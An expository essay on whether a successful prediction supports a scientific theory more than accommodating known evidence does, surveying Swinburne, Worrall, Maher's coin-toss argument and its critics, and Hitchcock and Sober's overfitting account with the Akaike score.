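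Swinburne (1997), in *Predictivism*, gives a better argument for the same conclusion. Suppose someone heats 1,000 pieces of metal and all of them expand, as the hypothesis that all metals expand when heated implies. If it matters that a scientist proposed this hypothesis before the experiment, scientists must be more likely to do so if it is true than if it is false, which Swinburne finds "massively implausible". The predictivist inequality requires the same condition, so predictivists have to explain how a theory's truth could be connected with when someone thought of it.

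Swinburne also explains why accommodation need not make a theory suspect. The 1,000 pieces fit equally well the hypothesis that these pieces expand when heated and all other metals do not, but nobody thinks they support it, because it is much less simple. He argues that people rightly thought Newton's theory of motion very probable when it first appeared, although it made no new predictions that anyone could test at once. Newton had derived Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's law of falling bodies from a few simple principles.

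But Swinburne concedes that a theory's origin matters when it reveals that someone has private information. In one of his examples, a card-sharper named Smith bets on the order of a pack that his rival Jones shuffles. Smith's hypothesis about the order deserves more trust if he bets after the shuffle, when he may have seen something, than if he bets before it, when Jones will try to make sure that he is wrong.

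In another example, the prediction deserves more trust. A physicist named Hawks always bases his theories on observations that he keeps to himself, and every theory of his that has made one correct new prediction has held up since. If his latest theory makes a correct new prediction, the result supports it more than it would have if it had been known beforehand. Swinburne adds that anyone who had Hawks's observations could ignore his record and judge the theory directly.

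A milder version of the Hawks example is common, although Swinburne presents these cases as abnormal. Most people who rely on a scientific theory have not seen all the evidence its author had, and could not assess it even if they had.

### Conditional and unconditional support

Worrall once accepted the null support thesis. Howson objected that it does not follow from the examples Worrall relied on. In the calculation with the ten values, setting the parameter left the probability of framework B as a whole at 5% but raised the probability of its fitted version from 0.5% to 5%. Evidence can therefore support a specific version of a theory without supporting the general idea behind it.

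Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, makes this distinction central. His main example is the yellow light of a sodium lamp. According to the wave theory, light consists of waves, but this core claim leaves the wavelength of sodium light open. A physicist who accepts the theory can find the wavelength by shining the lamp through two narrow slits, which produces a row of bright and dark fringes on a screen. The theory implies that

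λ = dX ÷ √(X² + D²)

where λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between the slits, D is the distance from the slits to the screen, and X is the distance from the central bright fringe to the next one. If the slits are 0.5 millimetres apart, the screen is 1,000 millimetres away, and the next fringe is 1.18 millimetres from the center, the wavelength comes out at about 0.00059 millimetres.

For someone who already accepts the wave theory, the measurement is practically conclusive evidence that sodium light has this wavelength. But it gives someone who doubts that light is a wave no reason to believe it, because a different value of X would have led the physicist to a different wavelength. Worrall calls this conditional support. The evidence supports the specific version of the theory only if the core theory has support from elsewhere.

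He compares this with a maneuver that some creationists have used, following Philip Gosse. They believe that God created the world in 4004 BC, and they explain fossils by supposing that he put patterns resembling skeletons into the rocks. The fossils give anyone who already believes in a creation in 4004 BC an excellent reason to adopt this version of it, but no reason to believe in such a creation in the first place. The physicist reasons in the same way, and Worrall thinks the only difference is that there was independent evidence for the wave theory.

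A core theory can gain such evidence when a version fitted to one result predicts another. The physicist can shine the same lamp through a single slit. If the slit is 0.1 millimetres wide and the screen is again 1,000 millimetres away, the first dark band should lie about 5.9 millimetres from the centre. The physicist has already fixed the wavelength and has nothing left to adjust. If the band is there, the result supports both the figure for the wavelength and the claim that light is a wave. Worrall calls this unconditional support.

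Evidence can also settle a part of a theory that isn't a number, such as the direction in which light vibrates. Fresnel and his colleague François Arago found that the fringes from two slits disappear when the light from one slit is polarized at right angles to the light from the other. Wave theorists concluded that light vibrates across its direction of travel, not along it as they had thought. The experiment supported this version of the theory only conditionally. But William Rowan Hamilton then used this version to work out how light should behave in certain crystals, and when Humphrey Lloyd's experiments agreed with his prediction, they supported the wave theory itself.

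Worrall's claim that fitted evidence gives the core theory no support is slightly too strong. In Howson's calculation, B's probability stayed at 5% because the chance of a 7 was the same under B as overall. If the chance of a 7 with neither framework correct had been 1% instead of 5%, B's probability would have risen to about 8%, and if it had been 20%, B's probability would have fallen to about 2%. In both cases, A would still have ended up ten times as probable as B.

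### Copernicus and Ptolemy

Evidence can also support a core theory unconditionally when it follows from the core with hardly any additions, even if people have known the evidence for centuries. Ancient astronomers knew that Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars but sometimes stops, moves westward for a while, and then turns east again. This retrograde motion refuted the simplest theory in which Mars circles a stationary earth, so Ptolemy's theory has Mars move around a smaller circle, an epicycle, whose center travels around the earth. The theory gives the backward motion if the epicycle's size and speed are chosen suitably.

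Copernicus placed the earth and Mars in orbit around the sun. The earth moves faster on a smaller orbit, so it regularly overtakes Mars, and as it does, Mars appears to move backward, as a slower car does from the window of a faster one. Copernicus did not have to add anything to his theory to explain this apparent backward motion, called retrograde motion. According to Worrall, it therefore supports the claim that the planets orbit the sun, but does not support Ptolemy's claim that the earth is stationary.

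This applies only to the fact that Mars moves backward. To get the exact amounts right, Copernicus also had to fit epicycles to the observations. Worrall notes that Ptolemy's epicycles bring Mars closest to the earth during its backward motion, so it should be brightest then, as it is. As far as he can tell, no follower of Ptolemy noticed this testable consequence. By Worrall's own standard, the observation gives the stationary earth some unconditional support, but it does not favor either theory because Copernicus's has the same consequence.

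### Needed or merely used

Musgrave objected that, on Zahar's view, a theory's support would vary with the route each scientist took to it. The same objection threatens any rule about which evidence a theorist used. Worrall avoids it by asking whether anyone would need the datum to build the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a datum gives unconditional support if there is some way to reach the theory without it, whether or not the theorist took it.

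Suppose Copernicus had started from retrograde motion and searched for an arrangement of the planets that would produce it. He would have used the datum without needing it, because putting the earth and Mars in orbit around the sun produces the backward motion without any adjustment. Now suppose a physicist guesses the wavelength of sodium light before anyone has measured it, and the fringes later confirm her guess. She did not use the fringes, but she could not have derived the wavelength from the wave theory without some measurement of sodium light. Her success therefore supports the wave theory no more than if she had calculated the wavelength from the fringes. Keynes's remark about lucky guesses implies the same conclusion.

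When several experiments could each fix the wavelength, a physicist needs to use only one, and any of them will do. The rest then count as independent evidence. Whether physicists start with two slits or one, they end up with the same theory and the same total support for it, so Musgrave's objection no longer applies.

On this account, a theorist's notebooks matter only as a clue to how the theory and the evidence are related. For example, if Einstein arrived at general relativity without using Mercury's orbit, then the orbit isn't needed to arrive at the theory. Worrall is therefore a weak predictivist, although he first defended use-novelty.

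It is hard to decide when a datum follows naturally from a core theory. Retrograde motion does not follow from Copernicus's core claim alone. Worrall points out that Mars could sit on an epicycle that starts to turn only when the earth overtakes it, and that exactly cancels the backward motion. He calls this assumption monstrous, but it is self-consistent and compatible with the claim that the planets orbit the sun. Rejecting it takes a judgment about plausibility, much like the one Howson needs for his initial probabilities. People who don't know a subject well enough to make such judgments may have to rely on something else, such as how often the theorist has been right before.

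## Maher: successful prediction shows that the method is reliable

Patrick Maher argues that a theorist's record can matter even when two people assert the same hypothesis on the same evidence. He is a weak predictivist because he treats a correct prediction as evidence about the method behind a hypothesis, meaning whatever led the theorist to it. If the method is reliable, its hypotheses deserve more trust.

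### A hundred tosses of a coin

Maher imagines two subjects who make claims about a coin that seems normal. The first subject watches 99 tosses and writes down the results, which look random. An experimenter asks him for the outcomes of the first 100 tosses. He reads back the 99 results and adds that the 100th will be heads.

The second subject has to predict all 100 tosses before the first toss. She gives a random-looking list of heads and tails that ends in heads. The experimenter tosses the coin 99 times, and every result matches her list.

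The people Maher asked put the chance of heads on the hundredth toss at about one half in the first case and close to certainty in the second. The first subject is probably guessing. A guesser would match the second subject's success only about once in 630 billion billion billion attempts, so it is far more likely that she has some way of knowing how the coin will land, even if nobody can think what it is.

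If the 99 results are the same in both cases, the two subjects assert the same hypothesis, and the same results support it. The only difference is that he used the results to form it and she did not. Keynes gave a lucky guess no credit for being made before the results were known, but 99 correct predictions are very good evidence that her hypothesis was not a guess.

### The argument in two steps

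Maher first works out a simplified case in which a method is either completely reliable or random. A reliable method produces only true hypotheses, while a hypothesis from a random method is no more likely to be true than one picked blindly. Let R be the proposition that the method is reliable. As before, H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and U is the proposition that the theorist used E in building H.

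The first step is to show that a correct prediction raises the probability of R by more than an accommodation does:

P(R given E and not-U) > P(R given E and U)

If a theory produced by a reliable method implies anything about E, what it implies is true. A theory produced by a random method can match E only by luck if the theorist did not use E, so a match in that case favors the view that the method is reliable. If the theorist had E from the start, a random method would have matched it just as surely as a reliable one, so the match does not help distinguish them.

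The second step goes from the method to the hypothesis. Let *d* be the chance that H is true if the method is random. Then, whether the theorist predicted E or accommodated it,

P(H) = P(R) + [1 − P(R)] × *d*

where both probabilities take account of E and of how the theorist used it. As long as *d* is less than 1 and is the same in both cases, a higher probability for R means a higher probability for H. The first step showed that prediction gives R the higher probability, so it gives H the higher probability too, which is the predictivist inequality.

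A smaller example shows the size of the effect. Suppose there is initially a 1 in 1,000 chance that a subject has a reliable method, which is odds of 1 to 999, and she calls ten tosses correctly. With a reliable method she was certain to do so, while a guesser had a chance of 1 in 1,024. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1,024, which raises the odds to 1,024 to 999, or a probability of about 51%. If her method is reliable, her eleventh call will be right, and if she is guessing, it has a 50% chance. The overall chance that it will be right is

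0.506 + 0.494 × 0.5 ≈ 0.75

If a subject watched the ten tosses and then recited them, the chance that his method is reliable is still 1 in 1,000. The chance that his eleventh call will be right is therefore 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.5, or 50.05%.

The same calculation for other numbers of calls gives these figures:

| Correct calls in a row | Chance that the method is reliable | Chance that the next call is right |
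|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 75.3% |
| 15 | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 99.95% |

The top row also applies to the subject who only watched, however many tosses he saw. Five correct calls add little confidence in the other subject's next call, because lucky runs of five are much more common than people who can foresee coin tosses. If the initial chance of a reliable method had been one in a million, even ten correct calls would have raised the probability of a correct eleventh call to only about 50.05%.

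Real methods are seldom perfect or useless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maher showed in 1990 that the result still holds if methods can have any degree of reliability. Suppose someone thinks at first that a subject's chance of calling a toss correctly is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. After ten correct calls, they should give the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of being right, or about 92%. That starting assumption is very generous for someone calling coin tosses, but it may be less unreasonable for a scientist in a field where theories often succeed.

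### What the argument assumes

Some of Maher's assumptions only simplify the mathematics, but most of the others are needed to guarantee the inequality. He considers showing when the inequality fails a merit of his account, because earlier predictivists seem not to have noticed that it could.

The argument works only if we are uncertain whether the method is reliable. If we were sure that the subject's method was reliable, we would trust her next call completely whether or not she had seen the earlier tosses. If we were sure she was guessing, we would attribute her ten successes to luck and give her eleventh call a 50% chance of being right.

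The argument also requires that, for a random method, the theorist's use of the evidence is not itself a clue to whether the hypothesis is true. Maher gives an odd case in which it is. The experimenter tosses the coin 100 times in advance. If the last toss was heads, he shows the subject the first 99 results, and if it was tails, he asks the subject to predict all 100. If a subject who has seen no results gets the first 99 right and predicts heads for the last, anyone who knows the experimenter's rule can tell that the last prediction is wrong, so the subject's success on the first 99 is evidence against the hypothesis.

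The argument also requires that the use of the evidence not be a clue to the method's reliability. If an institute shared its data only with its best theorists, for example, learning that one of its theorists had the data would be a reason to trust her methods, and this could outweigh the advantage of prediction.

A more technical assumption is about the part of the hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence, which in the coin example is the prediction of heads on the hundredth toss. Reliable and random methods may have different probabilities of adding this prediction, but the ratio of those probabilities must be the same whether or not the subject saw the other tosses.

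Maher shows that accommodation can be better evidence of a reliable method than successful prediction. He imagines a guesser who calls unseen tosses by reading from the top of a fixed list, whose first entry is tails and whose hundredth is heads. If the guesser has seen 99 tosses, he uses the first entry for the hundredth toss and calls tails. If he has seen none, he uses the hundredth entry and calls heads. Suppose we know that a subject without a reliable method would almost certainly guess in this way. Then a subject who calls heads after watching 99 tosses is almost certainly not guessing.

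Finally, Maher's argument requires that reliable methods be at least as likely as random ones to produce predictions about evidence the theorist does not have. He thinks a scientist who makes a bold prediction is probably confident in the method, and that such confidence is at least not a sign of a bad method. This is perhaps his most doubtful assumption, since people with poor methods are often confident too.

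Suppose guessers are ten times as willing as people with reliable methods to call unseen tosses. Someone who calls three tosses correctly is then slightly less likely to have a reliable method than someone who only watched, because the three successes multiply the odds of reliability by 8 but her willingness to try divides them by 10. Ten correct calls would multiply the odds by about 102 overall, which is strong evidence that she has a reliable method. A long enough run of successes can therefore outweigh the evidence from her willingness to try, but one or two successes may not.

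### Howson and Franklin's criticism

In *Maher, Mendeleev and Bayesianism*, Howson and Franklin (1991) concluded that Maher's arguments do not support predictivism. They agreed with him about the coin example and gave a shorter derivation of the result, but denied that science works the same way.

Maher's main scientific example was Dmitri Mendeleev, who used his periodic table to predict undiscovered chemical elements. Howson and Franklin took Mendeleev's method to be the theory of the periodic table itself. That theory implies that the elements exist, whether or not Mendeleev knew of them when he devised it. The discovery of the elements should therefore support the theory equally in either case.

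The coin example is different because a reliable method of calling tosses does not by itself imply any particular results. One subject listed the results in advance, so if her method is reliable, the tosses must match her list. The other subject watched the tosses first and would have listed whatever came up, so the reliability of his method implies nothing about how those tosses would land.

Howson and Franklin support their view with a fictional Mendeleev, as Hudson (2006) reports in *Howson on Novel Prediction*. This Mendeleev publishes his table after other chemists have found the new elements, and shows how well they fit. Later he reveals that he had worked out the table before anyone found them. Howson and Franklin think it absurd that learning this should change how strongly the elements support his theory.

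A similar revelation about the coin would give us good reason to trust the subject's next call much more. Suppose that after reciting the ten tosses, he opens a sealed envelope that witnesses have guarded since the day before, and it contains those ten results in order. Such a revelation seems to matter less in Mendeleev's case because chemists can examine the table and judge how coherent it is, whereas a random-looking list of tosses has no such coherence to assess.

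They also objected to Maher's idea of a method's reliability. According to Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, they thought that speaking of the chance that a theory is true, given that a particular attempt at theorizing produced it, stretches the notion of chance to "quite impossible lengths". A subject can predict many coin tosses, but a chemist may produce only one major theory in a lifetime. It is also unclear whether the chemist's method is looking for patterns, looking for patterns among the elements, or relying on that chemist's judgment, and each of these may succeed at a different rate.

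This is a serious objection to any exact figure for a scientist's reliability. It is a weaker objection to the inequality, which only requires that a successful prediction raise the probability that the method is reliable by more than an accommodation would. But without knowing roughly how often such attempts succeed, we can't tell whether a scientist's record is closer to the five correct calls in the table or to the fifteen.

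Howson and Franklin also objected, and Swinburne agrees, that the coin example does not work if other people have made all the other possible predictions. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses, so if 1,024 people each call a different one, exactly one of them must be right. Suppose there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone in this crowd had a reliable method. Someone was bound to win whether or not anyone had such a method, so the chance that the winner has one is still 1 in 1,000. The winner's eleventh call therefore deserves no more trust than that of the subject who only watched.

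Maher can accept this, because it concerns what else we know about the prediction. His argument applies only if we know roughly how many others tried and how their predictions differed, as well as whether the successful theorist used the evidence. Mayo raised a similar problem about researchers who search through many factors and report only the one that stands out.

### Maher's reply and a later exchange

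In *Howson and Franklin on Prediction*, Maher (1993) held that the criticisms failed. He made clear that use-novelty was what mattered to him. Syrjänen reports that Maher also required that we not already know what hypothesis the method will produce.

This condition helps explain the disagreement over Mendeleev. If his method is the theory of the periodic table itself, then anyone who has the theory already knows what the method yields. The condition fails, and prediction has no advantage, as Howson and Franklin found. But if the method is Mendeleev's way of searching for patterns among the elements, nobody could have been sure beforehand which table it would produce, and Maher's argument can apply. Howson and Franklin were asking how strongly the elements support a theory that chemists already have, while Maher was asking whether Mendeleev's success is also evidence of how good he was at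 finding theories.

Hudson later defended predictivism using Howson and Franklin's own derivation, in which *m* is the hypothesis that the subject has reliable advance information. He argued that a scientist's correct predictions confirm *m* just as a coin-caller's do, and that prediction has an advantage whenever *m* is not already certain. On his account, this advantage matters most when *m* is initially improbable.

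That is right for 99 tosses, but not in general. For the coin, the advantage of prediction is half the amount by which the successes raise the probability of *m*. If *m* starts at 90%, the subject who watched already deserves 95% trust, and prediction can add at most five percentage points. If *m* starts at one in a million, ten correct calls add only about a twentieth of a percentage point. The advantage is greatest when *m* starts out improbable but the run of successes is long enough to make it probable.

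In his reply, Howson found a mathematical mistake. Hudson had written that, even for the subject who was told the results, the evidence is much more probable if *m* is true than if it is false, but also that the evidence does not change the probability of *m*. By Bayes' rule, these claims cannot both be correct. Howson himself held that any particular run of results is equally probable whether or not this subject has advance information, because the subject will repeat whatever he hears.

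The mistake does not affect the result for the coin, on which Hudson and Howson agree, so the remaining question is whether the result carries over to science. One critic had accused Hudson of confusing credit for the scientist with support for the hypothesis. Hudson answered that *m* is a set of claims about the subject matter, such as Mendeleev's understanding of the elements, and not about the scientist's virtues. This answer seems to concede too much, because a set of claims about the elements is a theory, and if it implies the evidence, Howson and Franklin's argument applies to it. Maher's position is easier to defend because he takes reliability to be a feature of how the scientist works.

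### Lange's alternating tosses

In the philosopher Marc Lange's version of the coin example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the 99 results strictly alternate between heads and tails. One subject called them in advance and the other watched them, and both say the pattern will continue on the next toss. There seems to be little or no reason to trust one subject more than the other, although one predicted the evidence and the other accommodated it. Lange concludes that the original example did not show a difference between prediction and accommodation as such.

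Lange explains both versions with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's idea of an arbitrary conjunction, a statement made up of unrelated claims, so that establishing one gives no reason to believe the others. An example is the statement that gravity bends light and that the moon is 385,000 kilometers away. A random-looking list of tosses also appears to be an arbitrary conjunction, so the first 99 results seem to have no bearing on the hundredth. But if someone correctly predicted those 99 results, Lange argues, something we have not noticed probably connects the tosses. When the tosses alternate, everyone can see the connection without needing a successful prediction.

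Lange thinks that scientists who accommodate evidence tend to produce arbitrary conjunctions. His example is the physicist Hendrik Lorentz, whose theory of electricity and magnetism assumed that light travels through a medium called the aether. When experiments with light failed to detect any motion through the aether, Lorentz added the hypothesis that moving bodies contract. Evidence for the contraction did not support the rest of the theory, or vice versa. Lange believes this is essentially why Einstein rejected the hypothesis as ad hoc.

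The alternating tosses are less of a problem for Maher than they first appear, because his own formula implies that prediction should have almost no advantage there. In his second step, the advantage of prediction is the difference it makes to the probability of R, multiplied by 1 − *d*. The value of *d* is one half for random-looking tosses but close to 1 after a long alternating run, because the pattern will very probably continue no matter who predicts it. If *d* is 99%, and prediction again raises the probability of a reliable method from 0.1% to 51%, trust in the next call rises only from about 99.0% to 99.5%.

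Lange and Maher still disagree about what a successful prediction shows, and Maher's explanation covers the following case more naturally than Lange's. Suppose the experimenter tossed the coin the day before and the subject has secretly seen the record. The tosses are unrelated, so the list of results really is an arbitrary conjunction. Yet after 99 correct predictions we would be right to trust the hundredth, because the subject has a reliable source.

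Arbitrary conjunctions are also hard to identify. Syrjänen reports Worrall's objection that any set of data can be made to look unified in infinitely many ways, and that whether it counts as arbitrary depends on the theories available. A table of the positions of Mars might seem to be a mere list to someone who did not know Kepler's laws. If scientists can recognize arbitrary conjunctions themselves, they don't need to ask whether the theorist predicted the evidence. If they can't, Lange has to explain how they should use the theorist's history to judge, and he does not say whether they do so in practice.

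### Worrall's attempt to absorb Maher's view

Worrall argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013) that Maher never identifies a scientifically significant way in which it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first. He regards Maher's view as a "less than optimally formulated version" of his own. In Worrall's view, how much the evidence supports a theory depends on whether anyone would need that evidence to build the theory.

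One of his examples, which Syrjänen discusses, is a theorist who correctly predicts nine earthquakes in a row. Such a person must have a good theory of how earthquakes happen, and Worrall thinks the nine successes support that theory directly. There is no need to infer first that the theorist has a reliable way of producing theories, and then that this theory is probably true. Syrjänen adds that the successes would still support the theory if the theorist had reached it through shaky assumptions.

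Worrall's objection is convincing when other people can examine the theory. Seismologists can then work out what it implies about the nine earthquakes, and whether its author needed any of them to set a free parameter. But if the forecaster publishes only dates and places, nobody else has a theory to assess. Worrall could say that the successes are evidence that some good theory lies behind the forecasts, but this is hardly different from saying that the forecaster has a reliable method. People deciding whether to leave their homes before the tenth earthquake would have to reason as Maher does.

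Many scientific theories fall between these cases, since a reader may understand what a theory implies without being able to tell how well its assumptions fit the rest of the field. In a related argument, Roger White compares a theorist's reliability in reaching the truth to an archer's reliability in hitting a target.

Some philosophers resist any appeal to the theorist. Peter Lipton, for instance, objected that scientists are supposed to evaluate theories rather than theorists, and Syrjänen knows of no textbook that tells them to estimate a theorist's reliability before deciding how much credit to give a successful prediction. This is some evidence about how scientists think they should proceed, but it does not show that they would be wrong to use a theorist's record when they have little else to go on.

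### How a hypothesis was discovered

Maher argues that successful predictions give us reason to think that a method of discovery is reliable, and that this in turn is a reason to believe the hypotheses it produces. He therefore rejects the view, held by Popper and many other philosophers, that how someone came up with a hypothesis is irrelevant to how well the evidence supports it. He also rejects the related view that there is no "logic of discovery", meaning no way to identify methods of discovery that are more likely than others to yield true hypotheses.

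Swinburne disagrees. A dream gave the chemist August Kekulé the idea that the benzene molecule is a ring, but Swinburne says that the dream makes the theory neither more nor less probable on its evidence. He accepts that we should trust the subject who correctly called 99 tosses, but only because her success suggests that, like Hawks, the physicist with unpublished observations, she has information we lack. If we had conclusive proof that she had no such information, we would have to attribute her success to luck.

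Maher could agree with Swinburne about Kekulé's dream, since a single dream has no record of success. But if a chemist had dreamed the structures of ten molecules and all ten had proved correct, other chemists would have good reason to take the eleventh dream seriously before testing it. Once the eleventh structure had passed thorough tests, the dream would add very little support, because the tests alone would make the structure very probable.

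The record of a method therefore matters most for hypotheses that nobody has tested yet. In the ten-toss example, the eleventh call has a 75% chance of being right even though there is no evidence about that toss yet. Relying on that call means assuming that the subject uses the same method for the eleventh toss as for the first ten, which is easier to assume about coin tosses than about science. Maher notes that Mendeleev's success with the elements gave credit to looking for patterns as a method, and that physicists in the following century judged it a promising way to make sense of subatomic particles. Mendeleev's success was a reason to expect success in physics if his method was simply to look for patterns, but a much weaker reason if the method depended on his knowledge of chemistry.

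## Hitchcock and Sober: prediction guards against overfitting

Maher treats a successful prediction as a sign of a reliable method, but he does not say what unreliable methods get wrong. In a 2004 paper, Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober name one such fault, overfitting, and suggest that accommodation is defective only when the scientist's methods fail to guard against it.

### A straight line and a wavy curve

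Suppose a student hangs identical weights from a spring. Each weight stretches the spring by another 10 millimetres, but her readings can be off by a millimetre. For one to five weights she records 10, 21, 29, 41 and 49 millimetres.

The straight line that best fits these readings rises by 9.8 millimetres per weight. It misses every reading, in one case by 1.2 millimetres. A wavy curve with five adjustable coefficients can pass through all five readings exactly. But for six weights, where the true stretch is 60 millimetres, the line predicts 59.4 and the wavy curve predicts 30.

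The wavy curve goes wrong because it bends to follow the errors in the first five readings, and those errors have nothing to do with how the spring will behave under a sixth weight. The line can't bend, so it doesn't follow most of them. Mayo would add that the five readings did not severely test the wavy curve, since a curve of that kind would have passed through them no matter how the spring behaved.

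The student can't avoid the problem by choosing whichever curve fits best. A straight line is a special case of a wavy curve, with the coefficients that produce the bends set to zero, so the best wavy curve always fits at least as well as the best line. If she judged by fit alone, she would always end up with the most flexible curve she was willing to consider.

### The Akaike score

In the early 1970s the statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how much to mark down a flexible curve. His result applies to models, which in this context are families of curves, such as all the straight lines. Malcolm Forster and Sober introduced it to philosophers of science in 1994. A model's Akaike score is

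score = log-likelihood of its best-fitting curve − number of adjustable parameters

The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability that the curve gives to the data, and a higher figure means a closer fit. Suppose the best straight line for some data has a log-likelihood of −20. A line has two adjustable parameters, its height and its slope, so it scores −22. A curve with seven parameters fits better, with a log-likelihood of −17, but its score of −24 is lower than the line's. The curve makes the data about 20 times more probable than the line does, but it would have to make them about 150 times more probable to make up for its five extra parameters.

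The score estimates how well a model fitted to these data would fit new data from the same source, on average. A fitted curve partly follows the errors in the data used to fit it, so it fits those data even better than the true curve does, on average by half a unit of log-likelihood per parameter. Following those errors makes it fit new data worse than the true curve does, by another half unit per parameter. The fit to the old data therefore overstates how well the model would fit new data by about one unit per parameter, which is the amount Akaike subtracts.

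In *Simplicity in Model Selection*, the philosopher John Norton gives the example of a population that may be exactly half female. A random sample of 100 people contains 57 women. The hypothesis that 57% of the population is female makes this sample more probable than an even split does, but only by 0.98 units of log-likelihood. The Akaike score deducts one unit for treating the percentage as adjustable, so it narrowly favors the even split. With 58 women, it would have favored the adjustable percentage.

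The penalty matters less as data accumulate. If the seven-parameter curve captures a real pattern, doubling the data should roughly double its lead over the line, from three units to six. The penalty for the extra parameters is still five, so the curve now scores better than the line. If the curve was only fitting errors, its lead should stay about the same however much data is added.

Norton argues, against some philosophers, that Akaike's result does not prove that nature favors simple theories. Akaike's derivation assumes that the true relation belongs to the model under examination and that there are plenty of data, not that nature is simple. The penalty follows mathematically from those assumptions. Where they fail, there is no general principle of simplicity to fall back on.

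Norton also disagrees with the usual description of the score as a guide to predictive accuracy. He thinks it is a guide to the truth, since its derivation assumes that the true relation is somewhere in the model. A false theory can still forecast well, as the Greek myth of Demeter and Persephone did when it implied that barren seasons would always give way to fertile ones. Hitchcock and Sober make a more modest claim, since they use "better confirmed" to mean that a theory will forecast future data more accurately than its rival.

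### Penny and Annie

In Hitchcock and Sober's main example, two scientists end up with the same data. Penny Predictor bases her theory on the first part of the data and then accurately predicts the rest. Annie Accommodator has all the data before she proposes a theory that fits it. Hitchcock and Sober ask whether this difference is a reason to expect better forecasts from Penny's theory. Their answer depends on what the person judging the two theories knows.

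If the judge knows that Penny and Annie have proposed the same theory, it cannot be better confirmed when Penny proposes it than when Annie does, because it makes the same forecasts either way. Penny and Annie work side by side, so any reason Penny's success gives the judge to trust the theory applies equally when Annie proposes it. Maher's two coin subjects also asserted the same hypothesis, and he trusted one more than the other, but they were in separate scenarios, so the judge in one could not use the success in the other.

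Annie's forecast may even be more accurate than Penny's if the two agree on a model but fit it separately. Suppose the reading for six weights is 61 millimetres. Penny's line, fitted to five readings, gives 69.2 millimetres for seven weights. Annie's line, fitted to all six, gives 70.3, which is closer to the true value of 70. Penny can match Annie's forecast by refitting her line to all six readings, but then she has accommodated the sixth reading too.

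In another case the theories differ, but the judge can calculate their Akaike scores on all the data. If Annie's theory is the line that scored −22 and Penny's is the curve that scored −24, the judge should expect Annie's to forecast better. The score already accounts for the danger of overfitting, and according to Hitchcock and Sober the judge learns nothing more from the history of the two theories.

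Prediction makes a difference when the judge does not know what the theories are or how the scientists arrived at them. The judge knows only that Annie's theory fits the data, which could be because Annie found the pattern or fitted the errors. If Penny had fitted the errors in the first part of the data, her theory would probably have failed on the second part. Penny's success is therefore evidence that her theory has the higher Akaike score, even though the judge cannot calculate it.

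Hitchcock and Sober's predictivism is local because it holds only in cases like this last one, and weak because a judge who can check for overfitting directly does not need the prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hitchcock and Sober take no position on how often each case arises in science.

### Two inequalities and Lee's objection

The argument for the last case can be set out as two inequalities. Say that a scientist balances if she gives up some closeness of fit for simplicity, as the Akaike score recommends, and overfits if she does not. The inequality for Penny is

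P(accurate prediction given balancing) > P(accurate prediction given overfitting)

and the inequality for Annie is

P(close fit given balancing) < P(close fit given overfitting)

By Bayes' rule, an accurate prediction is evidence that Penny balanced, and a close fit is evidence that Annie did not.

Suppose half the scientists in a field overfit and half balance. A theory has an 80% chance of predicting new data accurately if it comes from a scientist who balances, and a 10% chance if it comes from one who overfits. After Penny's prediction succeeds, the probability that she balanced rises from 50% to about 89%. Suppose also that scientists who balance have a 90% chance of a close fit, and those who overfit have a 99% chance. After Annie achieves a close fit, the probability that she balanced falls slightly, from 50% to about 48%.

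Wang-Yen Lee, a critic listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that there is no good reason to believe the second inequality. Its plausibility does seem to depend heavily on what the judge counts as a close fit. If she means a perfect fit to readings that she knows are noisy, the inequality is very plausible. But if she has heard only that Annie's theory fits well, that would probably be true whether Annie was careful or careless.

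Without the second inequality, Hitchcock and Sober would have to give up the idea that a close fit counts against Annie, but they could still say that the judge has more reason to trust Penny. If the chance of a close fit were 95% for both kinds of scientist, Annie's fit would leave the probability that she balanced at 50%, still well below Penny's 89%.

The second inequality also implies that an accommodator like Annie can earn some trust without predicting anything. If a very close fit suggests overfitting, a looser fit suggests balancing. A judge who knows that the spring readings can be off by a millimetre should be reassured to learn that Annie's theory misses them by about that much.

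The first inequality is more secure, but how much it helps depends on the prediction. The wavy curve was wrong by 30 millimetres for six weights, but it is never wrong by more than about 2 millimetres between the weights the student had already tried. If Penny had predicted the stretch for four and a half weights, perhaps using a half-size weight, a fairly accurate answer would have been weak evidence that she had not overfitted. Successful predictions are better evidence against overfitting when they concern conditions unlike those of the original data.

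### Can the score replace prediction?

Hitchcock and Sober think a judge who has the Akaike scores can ignore who predicted what. Douglas and Magnus disagree, because the score is reliable only if its assumptions hold, and the judge cannot use the score itself to check them. A successful prediction gives her some independent assurance that they hold.

They also point out that the number of adjustable parameters can depend on how the scientist describes the model. The curve with seven parameters scored −24. Suppose its supporter writes the best-fitting values of six parameters into the theory and claims that only the seventh was ever adjustable. The curve is the same, but it now scores −18 and beats the line. Forster and Sober call this the sub-family problem. They proposed a way to rule out such moves within Akaike's framework, but Douglas and Magnus think no formal rule settles when a scientist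 may fix parameters in advance, because she may have good theoretical reasons for some of the values. But relabeling the parameters doesn't improve the curve's forecasts, so a test on new data would still reveal the overfitting.

These replies show that a judge will seldom be as certain of an Akaike score as Hitchcock and Sober's second case requires. But the prediction still serves as assurance against overfitting, so the replies do not show that prediction has value of its own. Douglas and Magnus accept that this assurance is worth less as data accumulate. For example, someone who has measured a desk gains almost nothing by correctly predicting that it will be the same width tomorrow.

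### From curves to theories

Hitchcock and Sober extend their account beyond curves to scientific theories. They compare a model to the core of a theory, such as Ptolemy's or Copernicus's, and treat details such as epicycles as its adjustable parameters.

Norton thinks Forster and Sober already went too far when they applied Akaike's result to the case for Copernicus. Akaike solved the problem of finding a true relation behind random errors, and the case for Copernicus does not essentially depend on random errors. The backward motion that Ptolemy's epicycles accommodated was not an observational error. Lorentz's contraction hypothesis is similar, since the experiments behind it were correct and he had not mistaken noise for a pattern.

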